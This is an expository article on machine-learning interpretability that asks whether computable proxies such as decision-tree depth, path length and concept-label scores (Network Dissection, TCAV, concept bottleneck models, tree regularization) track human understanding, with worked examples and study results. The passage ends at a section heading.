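# Interpretability with and without human concepts: do measures such as decision-tree depth track human understanding?

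## Two ways to say that a model is interpretable

Interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to make trained models understandable to people. A model here is a mathematical function whose internal settings a computer has adjusted on examples until it produces useful outputs, such as a diagnosis from an X-ray or a decision on a loan. Engineers choose the training procedure, but nobody writes the rules that the finished model follows. In a neural network, the kind of model behind current image and language systems, those rules take the form of millions or billions of numbers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes interpretability as an attempt to find out what a model has learned and what makes it behave as it does, which goes further than recording its outputs.

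Researchers disagree about how to establish that a model is interpretable. Some argue that an explanation has to be understood by somebody, so people should supply its terms or judge the result. Much of this work relies on concepts, which are properties that a person can name or recognise, such as "striped" or "wing". Annotators mark the images that show each concept, and a program then searches the network for internal activity that correlates with the label. Other researchers object that labels cost money, cover only what people already know and do not exist in some domains. They prefer a quantity that a computer can calculate from the model alone. The usual example involves a decision tree, a model that reaches its output through a sequence of questions, with each answer determining the next question. *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations* (Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2024)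 calls a classifier interpretable when a shallow tree can reproduce its outputs, whether or not a person understands the tree.

A human-involving method needs concepts, labels or judgements from people. A human-agnostic measure is a number that a computer derives from a model or its explanation without any of these. Both names are descriptions rather than established terms. A proxy is a number that researchers report in place of a test of human understanding.

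### The case for each side

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) define interpretability as "the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a ...". Leblanc (2023) goes further in *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, arguing that interpretability depends on how a particular judge makes sense of a model and on what that judge prefers, so it is an opinion that nobody can compute objectively. This seems too strong. Two readers with different tastes may both get lost in a tree with a thousand questions, and whether a reader predicts a model's output correctly is a matter of fact, even if it is a fact about that reader.

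Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues make a more formal argument for human concepts in *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025). They count a function as interpretable to a user if the user, after translating the inputs into her own terms, reaches the same result as the function. In their example, a model receives two yes-or-no variables and returns a third. The user reads the inputs as "is a one" and "is red", reads the output as "is even", and works out the answer from what she knows about numbers. The model is fully interpretable to her if her answer matches its output on every input, and partly interpretable if it matches on only some. Checking every input is practical only for very small models, because the number of possible inputs doubles with each added variable. An image of 100 black-or-white pixels has 2<sup>100</sup> possible versions, about 10<sup>30</sup>. If ten yes-or-no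 concepts carry all the information in the image that matters to the task, the user has only 1,024 combinations to check, but somebody must first find such concepts.

Pan and Zhang (2021), in *The Definitions of Interpretability and Learning of Interpretable Models*, object that human annotations of concepts are usually unavailable in real applications. Even with annotations, a model that must base its decisions on the annotated concepts may perform poorly if the annotators left out an important one. Searching a trained network for human concepts fails if the network never learned them.

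Tests on people have drawbacks too. In *Measuring algorithmic interpretability*, Lalor and Guo (2022) note that recruiting participants is expensive, that each result depends on the task in the study, and that the data don't show why one algorithm is easier to understand than another. They propose a "cognitive complexity" score instead, which a computer can calculate from an algorithm's structure and its intended users' prior knowledge. The score needs no user study, but it still depends on an assumption about what those users already know.

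Replacing interpretability with a number is also awkward. Lipton (2018), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, observes that people ask for interpretations when the available metrics fail to capture what they want, such as a hiring model that is ethical and legal as well as accurate. If they could write the missing aim as a function, they could train the model on it directly. A defender of tree depth could reasonably reply that depth only has to indicate whether a person can read the model and look for ethical or legal faults herself. But the value of depth then depends on a claim about readers.

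### Whose concepts go in, and who checks what comes out

People often conflate whether an interpretability method needs human concepts as input with whether anyone tests its result on people. These questions are independent, so all four combinations of answers are possible.

| | No test on people | Test on people |
|---|---|---|
| **Human concepts as input** | A score for how closely parts of a network match labelled concepts such as "striped" | An explanation in labelled concepts, with a user study of whether it helps participants predict the model's output |
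| **No human concepts as input** | The depth of a tree that reproduces the model, as in Bressan and colleagues | Unlabelled word groups from a topic model, in which participants look for a deliberate error, as Doshi-Velez and Kim describe |

The topic model in the last cell is a program that sorts the words of a document collection into groups without any labels. In the test, which Chang and colleagues introduced in 2009, the experimenter changes the program's output, for example by adding a word that doesn't belong to a group, and the participant has to find the change. People who find it reliably must have understood what the words in the group had in common, although nobody specified in advance what the groups should be.

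A method can use human labels throughout without showing that anyone understands the result. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) applied this distinction in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, which counted papers that included a human study. They did not count papers that had only compared their explanations with human labels or trained on data from people. Their database search returned 18,254 papers on explainable AI, of which 253 had wording in the title or abstract that suggested an evaluation with people. They read those 253, excluded 16 as off topic, and found a human study in 128 of the remaining 237.

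The 128 papers are 0.7% of the total, but the true share is probably higher, because the search phrases may have missed some user studies. Suh and colleagues cite an earlier survey of 300 papers from leading conferences, which found that one in five evaluated a method with users. They reply that even if their own count were ten times too low, the figure would be only 7%. By either estimate, most papers in the field do not test their methods with users, and many of the tests that exist are weak, asking participants little more than whether they found the explanation explainable.

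A measure's name does not reliably show where it belongs in the table. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) proposes four measures of the "human-interpretability" of concepts inside an image network. One of them, clarity, is meant to express how easily a person could see what a set of example images has in common. The program computes it from how similar a second network, DINOv2, finds each pair of images, so no person's rating enters the formula. Pan and Zhang's own method shows that the table's categories also overlap. They train a network one layer at a time, show a user what each unit responds to, and keep the units that the user finds meaningful. The method needs no labels in advance, but it relies heavily on human judgement. Because that judgement shapes the model, it cannot also serve as an independent test of the model.

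### Simulatability and three levels of evaluation

Tests on people most commonly measure simulatability, Lipton's name for the strictest form of transparency, meaning that a person can take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that produces the output. Lipton noted that the model's total size matters if the reader needs to hold the whole model in view, while the number of steps matters if the reader only needs to work out a single prediction. These two quantities differ greatly in decision trees. A full tree ten questions deep contains 1,023 questions, but any one prediction uses only ten of them.

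Lipton also concluded that no type of model is interpretable by nature, and that a deep enough tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network. Many users of decision trees ignore this. He distinguished simulatability from decomposability, which requires each part of a model to make sense by itself, as a question about blood pressure does to a doctor. A tree two questions deep is easy to simulate, but it explains very little if its inputs have meaningless code names.

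No fixed protocol exists for measuring simulatability. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) reports a survey that used the share of correct answers to multiple-choice questions about a formula's output, and it cites an earlier experiment that used the distance between people's estimates and a model's actual output. Other researchers don't measure simulatability. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) adopts Lipton's idea of a model that a person can inspect and calculate, and relies on a maximum depth to ensure that decision trees fit it. This assumes that limiting a tree's depth makes it simple enough for a person to work through, and that assumption needs evidence.

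Doshi-Velez and Kim set out when such a step is legitimate. They distinguish three levels of evaluation:

- **Application-grounded** evaluation puts the explanation in front of its real users at their real task. Molnar, in *Evaluation of Interpretability*, gives the example of radiologists who try out software that marks fractures in X-rays. The benchmark is how much an explanation by a human colleague would have helped.
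- **Human-grounded** evaluation keeps the people but simplifies the task, usually with lay participants. They may choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from an explanation and an input (forward simulation), or say what would have to change in the input for the output to change (counterfactual simulation).
- **Functionally grounded** evaluation involves no participants. A formal quantity such as sparsity or tree depth serves as a proxy for the quality of the explanation.

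Doshi-Velez and Kim consider proxies appropriate when a method is still immature, when an experiment on people would be unethical and, above all, when earlier human experiments have already validated the type of model or the quantity in question. For tree depth, the difference between validating the type of model and validating the quantity matters. Molnar suggests that if users are known to understand decision trees, depth may serve as the proxy, with shorter trees scoring better. But evidence that people understand trees supports only the choice of trees over some other type of model. A researcher who minimises depth relies on the further claim that a tree of depth 4 is easier to understand than one of depth 6, which that evidence does not establish.

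### Depth and average path length

We can define the two quantities using a small decision tree that filters mail. The first question is whether the sender is in the address book. If so, the message goes to the inbox. If not, the second question is whether the message contains a link. A message without a link also goes to the inbox. For a message with a link, the third question is whether the text mentions a payment. If it does, the message goes to the spam folder; otherwise it goes to the inbox. The tree has three questions and four endpoints, called leaves. Suppose half of all messages stop at the first leaf, a quarter at the second, and an eighth at each of the last two.

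The depth of a tree is the largest number of questions on any route from the first question to a leaf, here 3. The average path length is the number of questions per case, averaged over the data:

0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.125 × 3 + 0.125 × 3 = 1.75

A tree's depth depends only on its structure, whereas its average path length also depends on the cases that pass through it. If the mail changed so that each leaf received a quarter of the messages, the depth would still be 3 but the average would rise to 2.25.

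In a balanced tree with three questions and four leaves, every message meets exactly two questions, so the depth and average path length are both 2. The filter is a lopsided tree with the same number of questions and leaves, so the two tie on total size. The balanced tree is simpler by depth, but the lopsided tree is simpler by average path length on the original mail. Which verdict is right depends on what the reader has to do, so no calculation can settle it. Someone who checks messages one at a time will usually finish sooner with the lopsided tree, while someone who must list every way a message can end up as spam has to look through the whole of either tree.

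Both quantities are also used outside such toy cases. Average path length can act as a penalty during training, which steers a neural network towards behaviour that a short tree can imitate. Bressan and colleagues study depth. They fix a set of simple yes-or-no questions and ask how deep a tree must be to agree with a given classifier on all but a small share of cases. For sets of limited richness, they prove that only three outcomes are possible: no tree comes arbitrarily close; trees do, but no general limit on depth follows from the accuracy wanted; or one fixed depth suffices for every level of accuracy and every distribution of the data. The theorem is exact about depth, but its use of the word "interpretable" rests on the common assumption that shallow trees are the ones people can read.

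### What tracking would require

Lalor and Guo borrow from measurement theory the distinction between reflective and formative measures. A reflective measure, such as a reader's speed or accuracy, responds to how interpretable a model is, while a formative measure helps to determine it. They give tree depth as an example of a formative measure, on the grounds that changing the depth changes the model's interpretability. No experiment could refute that statement if it is a definition, but if it is a claim about the world, it predicts that readers' speed and accuracy will change with depth, which an experiment can test.

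At a minimum, then, the quantity and the readers must put models in the same order. Rank correlation measures how closely two orderings agree, from −1 when one is the reverse of the other to 1 when they are identical. Spearman's rank correlation, the most common version, is 0.8 if depth orders four models A, B, C, D and readers' error rates order them A, C, B, D.

High agreement between a measure and human understanding can mislead if the models in the study differ enormously. Almost any measure of size will rank a tree of depth 3 as easier than one of depth 30, as readers would, but designers mostly choose between similar models, so the measure has to order those correctly.

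The correlation also has to hold for tasks and readers outside the original study. Doshi-Velez and Kim give reasons to doubt that it will. A decision at a hospital bedside allows seconds for an explanation, while a scientist may spend days on one. Experts may also prefer a somewhat larger model that confirms facts they know to a smaller, more opaque one, which would partly reverse the order that depth predicts for them. A correlation from one group of students on one task is therefore evidence about that group and task, and the study has to be repeated with other readers and tasks to show that the correlation holds more widely.

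The hardest requirement is that a measure still tracks understanding after it has been optimised. A researcher may find that depth correlates with difficulty in trees designed without regard to depth, and then build an algorithm that minimises depth. The algorithm will favour any change that lowers depth, including changes that do not help the reader, such as packing three plain questions into one convoluted question. The original correlation came from trees without that trick, so it is not evidence about trees that rely on it. Human ratings can be abused in the same way, and Lipton warns that explanations optimised to satisfy subjective demands can become both plausible and misleading. So after minimising a measure, researchers need another experiment in which people work with the resulting models.

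## Scoring networks against labelled human concepts

Methods that rely on labelled concepts either look for those concepts in a trained network or train a network to use them. Researchers have applied these methods mainly to image networks. Three of the best known are Network Dissection, TCAV and the concept bottleneck model. These three differ in how much labelling they need and how closely they tie a concept to the model's output, but each can find only concepts that somebody has listed.

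### Network Dissection

An image network processes a picture in successive layers, each containing many units. A unit applies the same small pattern test at every position in the picture, so its output is a coarse map with high values wherever the pattern occurs. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) asked whether single units correspond to things that people have words for. They merged several existing image collections into a dataset, Broden, with labels for 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and whole scenes. For most concepts, the labels mark the exact pixels where the concept appears.

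The method treats every unit as a possible detector of every concept:

1. Run all the Broden images through the network and record the unit's maps.
2. Find the threshold that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across the whole dataset.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of its picture and mark the pixels above the threshold as active.
4. Count the pixels that are both active and labelled with the concept, and divide by the number that are active, labelled or both.

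The result is called intersection over union. Suppose a unit is active on 10,000 pixels, the label "wheel" covers 30,000 pixels, and 2,000 pixels belong to both groups:

2,000 / (10,000 + 30,000 − 2,000) = 2,000 / 38,000 ≈ 0.053

Bau and colleagues count a unit as a detector if its score exceeds 0.04, so this unit is a wheel detector, even though 80% of its active pixels lie outside wheels and it misses 93% of the wheel area. If a unit exceeds the cut-off for several concepts, it keeps the label with the highest score. A layer's interpretability is the number of different concepts that have a detector. The cut-off affects the number of detectors, but the researchers found that it hardly affected which networks scored higher.

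The threshold can exclude units that detect large concepts. Each unit is active on roughly 0.5% of the image area, so if sky covered 15% of the pixels, a unit that responded only to sky could score at most about 0.5/15, or 0.033, which is too low to pass.

The method depends completely on labels that people supply in advance. Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a unit that responds to something recognisable will score badly if Broden has no label for it. The score doesn't distinguish such a unit from one that responds to nothing in particular.

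### TCAV

Network Dissection also doesn't test whether a unit affects the network's answer. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, measure that effect directly with Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV). The user defines a concept by collecting pictures of it, such as photographs of striped objects, without having to outline anything. In one of their tests, 30 pictures per concept from a search engine were enough.

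The calculation uses one layer of a trained network. Each picture produces a list of numbers at that layer, which we can treat as a point in a high-dimensional space. The program fits a flat boundary between the points for striped pictures and the points for random pictures. The concept activation vector is perpendicular to this boundary and points towards the striped side.

Next, the program takes pictures from one class, such as zebras, and works out whether a tiny step in the striped direction would raise the network's score for "zebra":

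S(x) = ∇h(x) · v

Here v is the concept direction, scaled to length 1, and ∇h(x) is how quickly the zebra score changes with each number in the layer. If the layer had only two numbers, a gradient of (2, −1) and a direction of (0.6, 0.8) would give 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 0.4, which is positive, so more "stripedness" would raise that picture's score. The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures with a positive result, such as 0.83 if 83 out of 100 are positive. Because only the sign counts, a score of 1 could mean that stripes raise every picture's score by a large amount or a negligible one.

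Even a random collection of pictures produces some boundary, so the researchers repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random pictures each time. They discard a concept unless its scores differ significantly from 0.5.

"Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution" also tested TCAV in a case where the researchers could check independently what the network relied on. They printed captions on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and trained four networks, varying how often the caption was wrong. A network that relied on the captions would do badly on pictures without them. The TCAV scores for "image" and "caption" closely matched the results of this check, which is good evidence that the score describes the model. The test didn't measure whether people understand the model better after seeing the score.

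TCAV needs far less labelling than Network Dissection, but an analyst still has to think of each concept to test. Kim and colleagues found that "arms" mattered more to the class "dumbbell" than the other concepts they tried. An earlier visualisation had shown a dumbbell with an arm attached. An analyst who tested only colours and textures would have got valid scores but no hint that arms were involved.

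### Concept bottleneck models

Network Dissection and TCAV examine networks that are already trained, whereas *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) builds the concepts into the model. One part of the model, g, predicts the labelled concepts from the picture x, and another part, f, predicts the answer from those concept predictions alone, so the whole model is f(g(x)).

They compared three ways of training it. In the independent version, f learns from the true concept labels and g learns separately. In the sequential version, g learns first and f then learns from g's predictions, mistakes included. The joint version trains both parts together by minimising

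error on the answer + λ × error on the concepts,

where a small λ lets the model neglect the concepts in favour of the answer.

The researchers tried all three on knee X-rays, where the task is to grade arthritis from 0 to 3, and on photographs of 200 bird species. The standard model in the comparison uses no concept labels.

| Model | Knee X-rays: typical error in grade | Birds: share misclassified |
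|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Standard | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The bottleneck did not increase the error on the X-rays, but it raised the error on the birds by more than six percentage points unless joint training allowed the model to adjust the concepts to suit the task.

This method needs the most human labour of the three. The bird dataset has 11,788 photographs and the model uses 112 yes-or-no attributes, so there are about 1.3 million labels. Many of them were unreliable, so Koh and colleagues replaced them with a majority vote for each species. If more than half of the crows were labelled as having black wings, they gave every crow that label. For the X-rays, radiologists had assessed ten clinical variables, such as bone spurs and the narrowing of the joint space.

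In return, a user can correct a concept and see the answer change. A radiologist who notices that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image can delete the spur, and the model will recalculate the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated these corrections by inserting the true labels. Correcting two of the ten variables reduced the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. No radiologist took part, and the researchers say that showing a benefit to doctors would require more careful human studies.

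Pan and Zhang's objection that annotators may leave out an important concept applies to any strict bottleneck. Koh and colleagues discuss adding a direct path from the picture to the answer, which would recover the missing information. But that path might also carry information about the listed concepts, so the answer could still reflect a concept's original value after someone corrects it. With or without the direct path, the model has no named output for the missing concept.

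### The argument from limited vocabulary

Leaving one concept out of a vocabulary can reduce how much it explains by far more than that concept's share of the vocabulary. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) illustrates this with a model that receives several independent bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and outputs whether the number of ones is odd. If we know every bit, we can predict the output perfectly. If we know all but one, we can only guess, because the unknown bit decides the answer, so a vocabulary with 99 of the 100 relevant concepts would explain nothing about this model.

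They use it to motivate a completeness score, which measures how much of a model's accuracy the concepts can account for:

completeness = (accuracy from the concepts alone − accuracy of guessing) / (accuracy of the model − accuracy of guessing)

To estimate the first term, the program trains another network to recover the answer from how strongly each concept is present. If the model is right 90% of the time, guessing is right 10% of the time, and the network using only the concepts is right 70% of the time, completeness is (70 − 10)/(90 − 10), or 0.75. In the example with the bits, completeness drops from 1 to 0 when one bit is missing.

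A low score suggests that the user should look for more concepts, but doesn't show which ones. Because the calculation compares accuracies, a set of concepts could score highly even if it leads to the right answers in a different way than the model does.

Real vocabularies are rarely as fragile as the one in the example with the bits, since most real concepts overlap, but overlap causes a different problem. If "grass" is missing from the list and most labelled cows stand on grass, the network's response to grass may show up as a high score for "cow". The user then gets a wrong explanation with no sign that a concept is missing.

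New methods still rely on predefined labels. *ConceptTracer* (Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner, 2026) compares the neurons of a network for tabular data with diagnostic codes from hospital emergency records. One of its two measures, selectivity, divides a neuron's association with one diagnosis by the sum of its associations with all listed diagnoses. If a neuron's associations are 0.2 with heart failure, 0.1 with shock and 0.1 with obesity, its selectivity for heart failure is 0.5. Adding a fourth diagnosis with an association of 0.4 lowers this to 0.25, although the neuron is the same. Knauer and colleagues acknowledge that the measure depends on the size of the list and covers only the concepts in it. With their lists, fewer than 1% of neurons were significantly associated with and selective for a specific concept, but this doesn't show that the rest encode nothing a doctor would recognise.

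### Different labelled images, different explanations

Even when the vocabulary contains a concept, the result depends on which pictures illustrate it. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) explained one network, which sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene, using two labelled datasets. These were ADE20k (19,733 images) and Pascal (10,103 images), both part of Broden.

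The researchers first fitted a simple model that predicts the network's output from the labelled concepts in the picture. The main concepts for "hockey arena" were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k, but plaything and road with Pascal. Network Dissection's results also depended on the dataset. Of 123 neurons labelled with both datasets, 60 received very different labels. One was labelled a pool-table detector with ADE20k and a horse detector with Pascal.

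A neuron may respond to both pool tables and horses, in which case each label would be right but incomplete. Ramaswamy and colleagues considered this and found that the concept from one dataset usually scored below the 0.04 cut-off in the other. So for most of these neurons, at least one label fails on new pictures.

For TCAV, they calculated directions for 32 concepts from each dataset and compared them by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. The average was below 0.1, yet the directions from both datasets did well at separating pictures with the concept from pictures without it. Many different boundaries can evidently separate the same concept, and the choice among them depends on what else is in the pictures. Dogs, for instance, appear in 12% of Pascal images and 0.5% of ADE20k images. Kim and colleagues' significance test would not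 detect this dependence, because it varies the random pictures and keeps the concept pictures fixed.

Ramaswamy and colleagues also question whether a network could be using the concepts at all. Explaining "bathroom" by "bathtub" suggests that the network recognises the tub and infers the room, so tubs should be easier to learn than bathrooms. They measured how learnable each concept and scene class was with normalised average precision, which is how reliably a classifier ranks pictures that contain something above those that don't, adjusted for how common it is. The median was 7.6% for the Broden concepts and 37.5% for the scene classes. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, and all five concepts that an existing method used to explain it scored lower, from 39.9% for "toilet" to 9.6% for "screen door".

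This comparison somewhat favours the classes. The researchers took the class figures from the network trained on those classes, but for the concepts they fitted only a linear classifier to the features of a network trained for another purpose. They repeated the test with features from a scene network and found no significant difference, but they didn't train a full network on the concepts. Koh and colleagues did so for birds and predicted the 112 attributes with an average error of 3%, helped by their cleaned-up labels. A simple classifier trained on the features of their standard network had an error of 9%. A concept may therefore be learnable but absent from a network whose training didn't require it. This is a reason to distrust explanations that apply such concepts to an already trained network, but a weaker objection to bottleneck models.

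### Does a match with a label amount to understanding?

The case for labelled concepts depends on the assumption that people understand part of a network if they know the word a program has matched to it. This is true only if the word describes what the part responds to, the part affects the output in the way the word suggests, and people can use the word to predict what the model will do.

To test Network Dissection's labels, Bau and colleagues showed raters 15 images for each unit, with the most active regions highlighted, and asked whether a phrase described most of them. They included only units for which raters had accepted an earlier description written by a person. In the highest layer, raters accepted 71% of Network Dissection's labels, while a second group accepted 91% of the human descriptions. In the lowest layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. The labels are thus reasonably good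 for objects and poor for simple patterns, for which Broden has few suitable words. When the program's label differed from the human description, it was sometimes plausible but misleading. For example, people described one unit as a window detector, but its best match in Broden was the texture "chequered".

Bau and colleagues also showed that the number of matches can change without any change in the network's behaviour. They mixed the 256 units of one layer by a random rotation, so that each new unit was a blend of the old ones, and undid the rotation in the next step. The network's outputs stayed exactly the same, but the number of concepts with a detector fell by 80%. They conclude that interpretability is a separate property from accuracy, and that training aligns units with human concepts more often than chance would. That seems right if a reader looks at one unit at a time. But TCAV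 uses a direction in the layer, which can involve any combination of units, and a rotation only turns that direction along with everything else. TCAV should therefore give almost identical results for the original and rotated networks, even though Network Dissection scores them very differently.

A unit can also match its label without affecting the output in the way the label suggests. Koh and colleagues trained one joint bottleneck model on the X-rays with λ set to only 0.01. Its concept units kept their clinical names, but replacing the units' values with the true labels slightly increased the model's error. A doctor who corrected the values of units such as "bone spur" would therefore have made the model's predictions slightly worse.

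The best evidence on readers comes from Ramaswamy and colleagues, who recruited 125 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Participants saw ten photographs and ticked the concepts they could see in each. Each ticked concept added to or subtracted from the scores of four scene classes, and the highest-scoring class was the prediction of the model's output. Separate groups worked with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, while a fourth group saw only ten example images for each class instead of concepts.

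| Explanation | Median time per image | Concepts in the image that participants recognised | Correct predictions of the model's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 s | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 s | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 s | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example images | 11.6 s | – | 60.0% |

Guessing would have been right 25% of the time, so the concepts helped, but hardly more than example images, and they took longer to use. The researchers had chosen only photographs for which the annotators' labels led to the model's output, so anyone who ticked exactly the labelled concepts would have scored 100%. The errors therefore arose because participants and annotators identified different concepts in the same photograph. A network can match the annotators' "bedclothes" label perfectly and still leave a reader with the wrong answer, because she has a different idea of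 bedclothes or overlooks them.

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend an upper limit of 32 concepts, based mainly on what participants preferred. When participants chose between explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 concepts, knowing how often each was correct, 82% chose 8, 16 or 32 and only 6% chose 64. Because a computer can count concepts, the study is also a small test of whether such a count can stand in for human understanding. With more concepts, participants worked more slowly and did worse at recognition, as expected if the count measures difficulty, but the share of correct predictions barely changed between 8 and 32. Whether the count tracks understanding therefore depends on which of these results is used to measure understanding.

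Kim and colleagues showed that TCAV scores were correct for their networks, but their paper describes no participants who saw the scores. Their experiment with 50 people tested saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a network's output. Participants looked at maps for captioned pictures and rated how important the picture and the caption were to the network. Their ratings were right 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and they were about as confident when wrong as when right. Yeh and colleagues write in their review that people almost always succeeded when given TCAV scores instead, a result the original paper does not report.

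### Vocabularies without annotators

Supporters of concept-based explanations can reply that machines could supply the concepts. *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2025), a survey of work up to July 2023, distinguishes four kinds of concept: those that people define, groups of similar examples that a network has learned, typical training examples or parts of them, and phrases from a language model. Only the first kind generally needs annotated data.

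Designers can build a bottleneck without annotators by using phrases from a language model. The language model lists attributes for each class, such as "a bird with bright feathers" for a parrot. A vision-language model, trained on pictures paired with text, then scores how well each phrase fits each picture. This removes the need for the 1.3 million bird labels, and the list can be as long as the designer likes. But people wrote most of the text that both models learned from, so the method still depends on human input, which is now in the models' training data and harder to inspect than the bird dataset. The vision-language model may also give "bright feathers" a high score because texts about parrots often mention them, even if the parrot in the picture is in shadow. The limited-vocabulary argument still applies to anything that people seldom put into words.

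Concepts that a program discovers in the network avoid this particular limit. *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) places a sparse autoencoder inside an image classifier. The autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the classifier's internal activity as a few active features out of many. The classifier's final answer depends only on these features, and each feature's contribution to a class score can be calculated exactly. Some features correspond to things that the usual part annotations omit, such as a ship's mast, or include only as part of something larger, such as the blaze on a dog's face. People can recognise these things when they see them, so their absence shows that the annotators' list is incomplete, which supports the argument from limited vocabulary.

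Discovered features come without names, so Parchami-Araghi and colleagues needed another way to judge them. Their C²-score uses DINOv2, the network behind the clarity measure in SemanticLens. For each image in which a feature is active, the method averages DINOv2's description of the highlighted region. It then measures how similar these averages are across images and subtracts the similarity expected for randomly highlighted regions. As with clarity, no annotator contributes to the score, but human judgement enters through the choice of DINOv2. The team chose it because it is good at matching corresponding parts of different objects, a skill that researchers measure with human-annotated benchmarks. They also report that the score correlates with how interpretable users find the features.

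Hoarau, Zhu and Nguyen (2026), in *OPTIMUS-Prime*, go furthest in removing people from the definition of a concept. They define a concept as whatever information activates a given neuron, and deliberately don't require that a person be able to interpret it. Their method, OPTIMUS, looks for a set of neurons that guarantees the model's answer, and from which no neuron can be removed without losing that guarantee.

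A small example shows how this works. Suppose three neurons have values between 0 and 1, and the model answers "cat" rather than "dog" whenever

3a + b − 2c > 0.

For one picture, a = 0.9, b = 0.8 and c = 0.3, so the sum is 2.9 and the answer is "cat". If a stays at 0.9 and the others take their worst possible values, b = 0 and c = 1, the sum is still 0.7, so a alone guarantees the answer. If a may vary too, the sum can fall to −2. The explanation is therefore the single neuron a. With more classes, the guarantee has to hold against every other class. OPTIMUS starts with all the neurons and removes them one at a time for as long as the remaining ones guarantee the answer.

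The guarantee improves on a label match because it concerns the output itself and doesn't depend on a vocabulary. It applies only if the model's last step is linear and the neurons' values are bounded. It covers every combination of values, including ones that no picture would produce, and this makes the explanations long. On a task with only three classes (cat, dog and bird), the search that gave the shortest explanations still needed an average of 354 of the 512 neurons. These neurons have no names, and there are more than ten times as many of them as the limit that Ramaswamy and colleagues propose for concepts with familiar names.

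Hoarau and colleagues accept that such concepts may be too abstract for people to interpret directly. They therefore trace the selected neurons back to the picture and show users a heatmap instead of a list of neurons. They describe the heatmap as interpretable, but the viewer still has to decide whether the bright area stands for an ear, a texture or an outline. One of the two techniques used to draw it, Integrated Gradients, also produced some of the saliency maps in Kim and colleagues' experiment, where participants did little better than chance. Limiting the map to a minimal set of neurons might make it easier to read, but Hoarau and colleagues report no test with participants.

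## Training a network so that a short decision tree can imitate it

Concept bottleneck models become readable because their designers train them on labelled concepts. Tree regularization needs no concept labels. During training, it penalises a network if a decision tree would need many questions to imitate it. *Beyond Sparsity* (Wu, Hughes and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method, and *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization* (Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2021) extended it to images and further datasets. The researchers were aiming for simulatability in Lipton's sense, but nobody can work through thousands of weights by hand. Because many different networks can solve the same task about equally well, they hoped to steer training towards one that behaves like a small tree.

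### The penalty and its missing gradient

Ordinary training minimises a network's error on its examples. Tree regularization minimises

error on the examples + λ × average path length of a tree that imitates the network,

where λ sets how much accuracy the designer will give up for a shorter tree. Suppose one network has an error of 0.30 and a path length of 12, and another has an error of 0.32 and a path length of 5. With λ = 0.01 the totals are 0.42 and 0.37, so the second network wins. With λ = 0.001 they are 0.312 and 0.325, and the first wins.

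The program calculates the path length in four steps:

1. Run a set of examples through the network and record its yes-or-no answers.
2. Train a decision tree to reproduce those answers from the same inputs.
3. Prune branches that don't make the tree more accurate on examples held back for this purpose.
4. Count the questions that each example meets in the tree, and take the average.

The tree is a surrogate, trained to reproduce the network's answers, including the wrong ones. Wu and colleagues chose average path length over the total number of questions in the tree because a person simulating one prediction follows only one path. A total would also penalise a tree that settles most cases quickly but needs long branches for a few unusual ones. In 2021 they tried the total as a penalty and got worse results. As λ rose, the networks tended to jump from complex and accurate to simple and inaccurate,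 with little in between.

Networks are trained by gradient descent, which calculates how the quantity to be minimised would change if each weight changed slightly. This doesn't work for path length. A tiny change in one weight usually leaves all the network's yes-or-no answers unchanged, so the tree and its path length stay the same and the gradient is zero. If the change does flip an answer, the tree may end up with different questions, and the path length jumps. In both cases, there is no usable gradient to show which way to move the weights.

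The researchers solve this by training a second, much smaller network to estimate the path length from all the weights of the main network. The estimate changes smoothly with the weights, so it has a usable gradient. Each training example for this estimator pairs one full set of weights with its true path length, and training minimises the squared error of the estimates. Many of these pairs come from the main network's own training. Since each training step supplies only one pair, and a network can have thousands of weights, the researchers add pairs from random weights and from fresh training runs. They also discard old pairs and retrain the estimator regularly, because the main network's weights keep moving away from those the estimator was trained on.

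Training therefore minimises an estimate of the path length, and the estimate can be poor. *Regional Tree Regularization for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks* (Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2019) describes a test in which the estimators had too few examples and the penalty had almost no effect. Random choices in the tree-building software also caused errors, because the same network could get trees with different path lengths. Fixing those choices reduced the estimators' average squared error from 0.116 to 0.024.

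The path length also depends on how the tree is built. The analyst sets the minimum number of examples allowed in a leaf, and raising it shortens the tree without any change in the network. This minimum was 1,000 for the medical and speech tasks in the 2021 paper.

### Accuracy at a given path length

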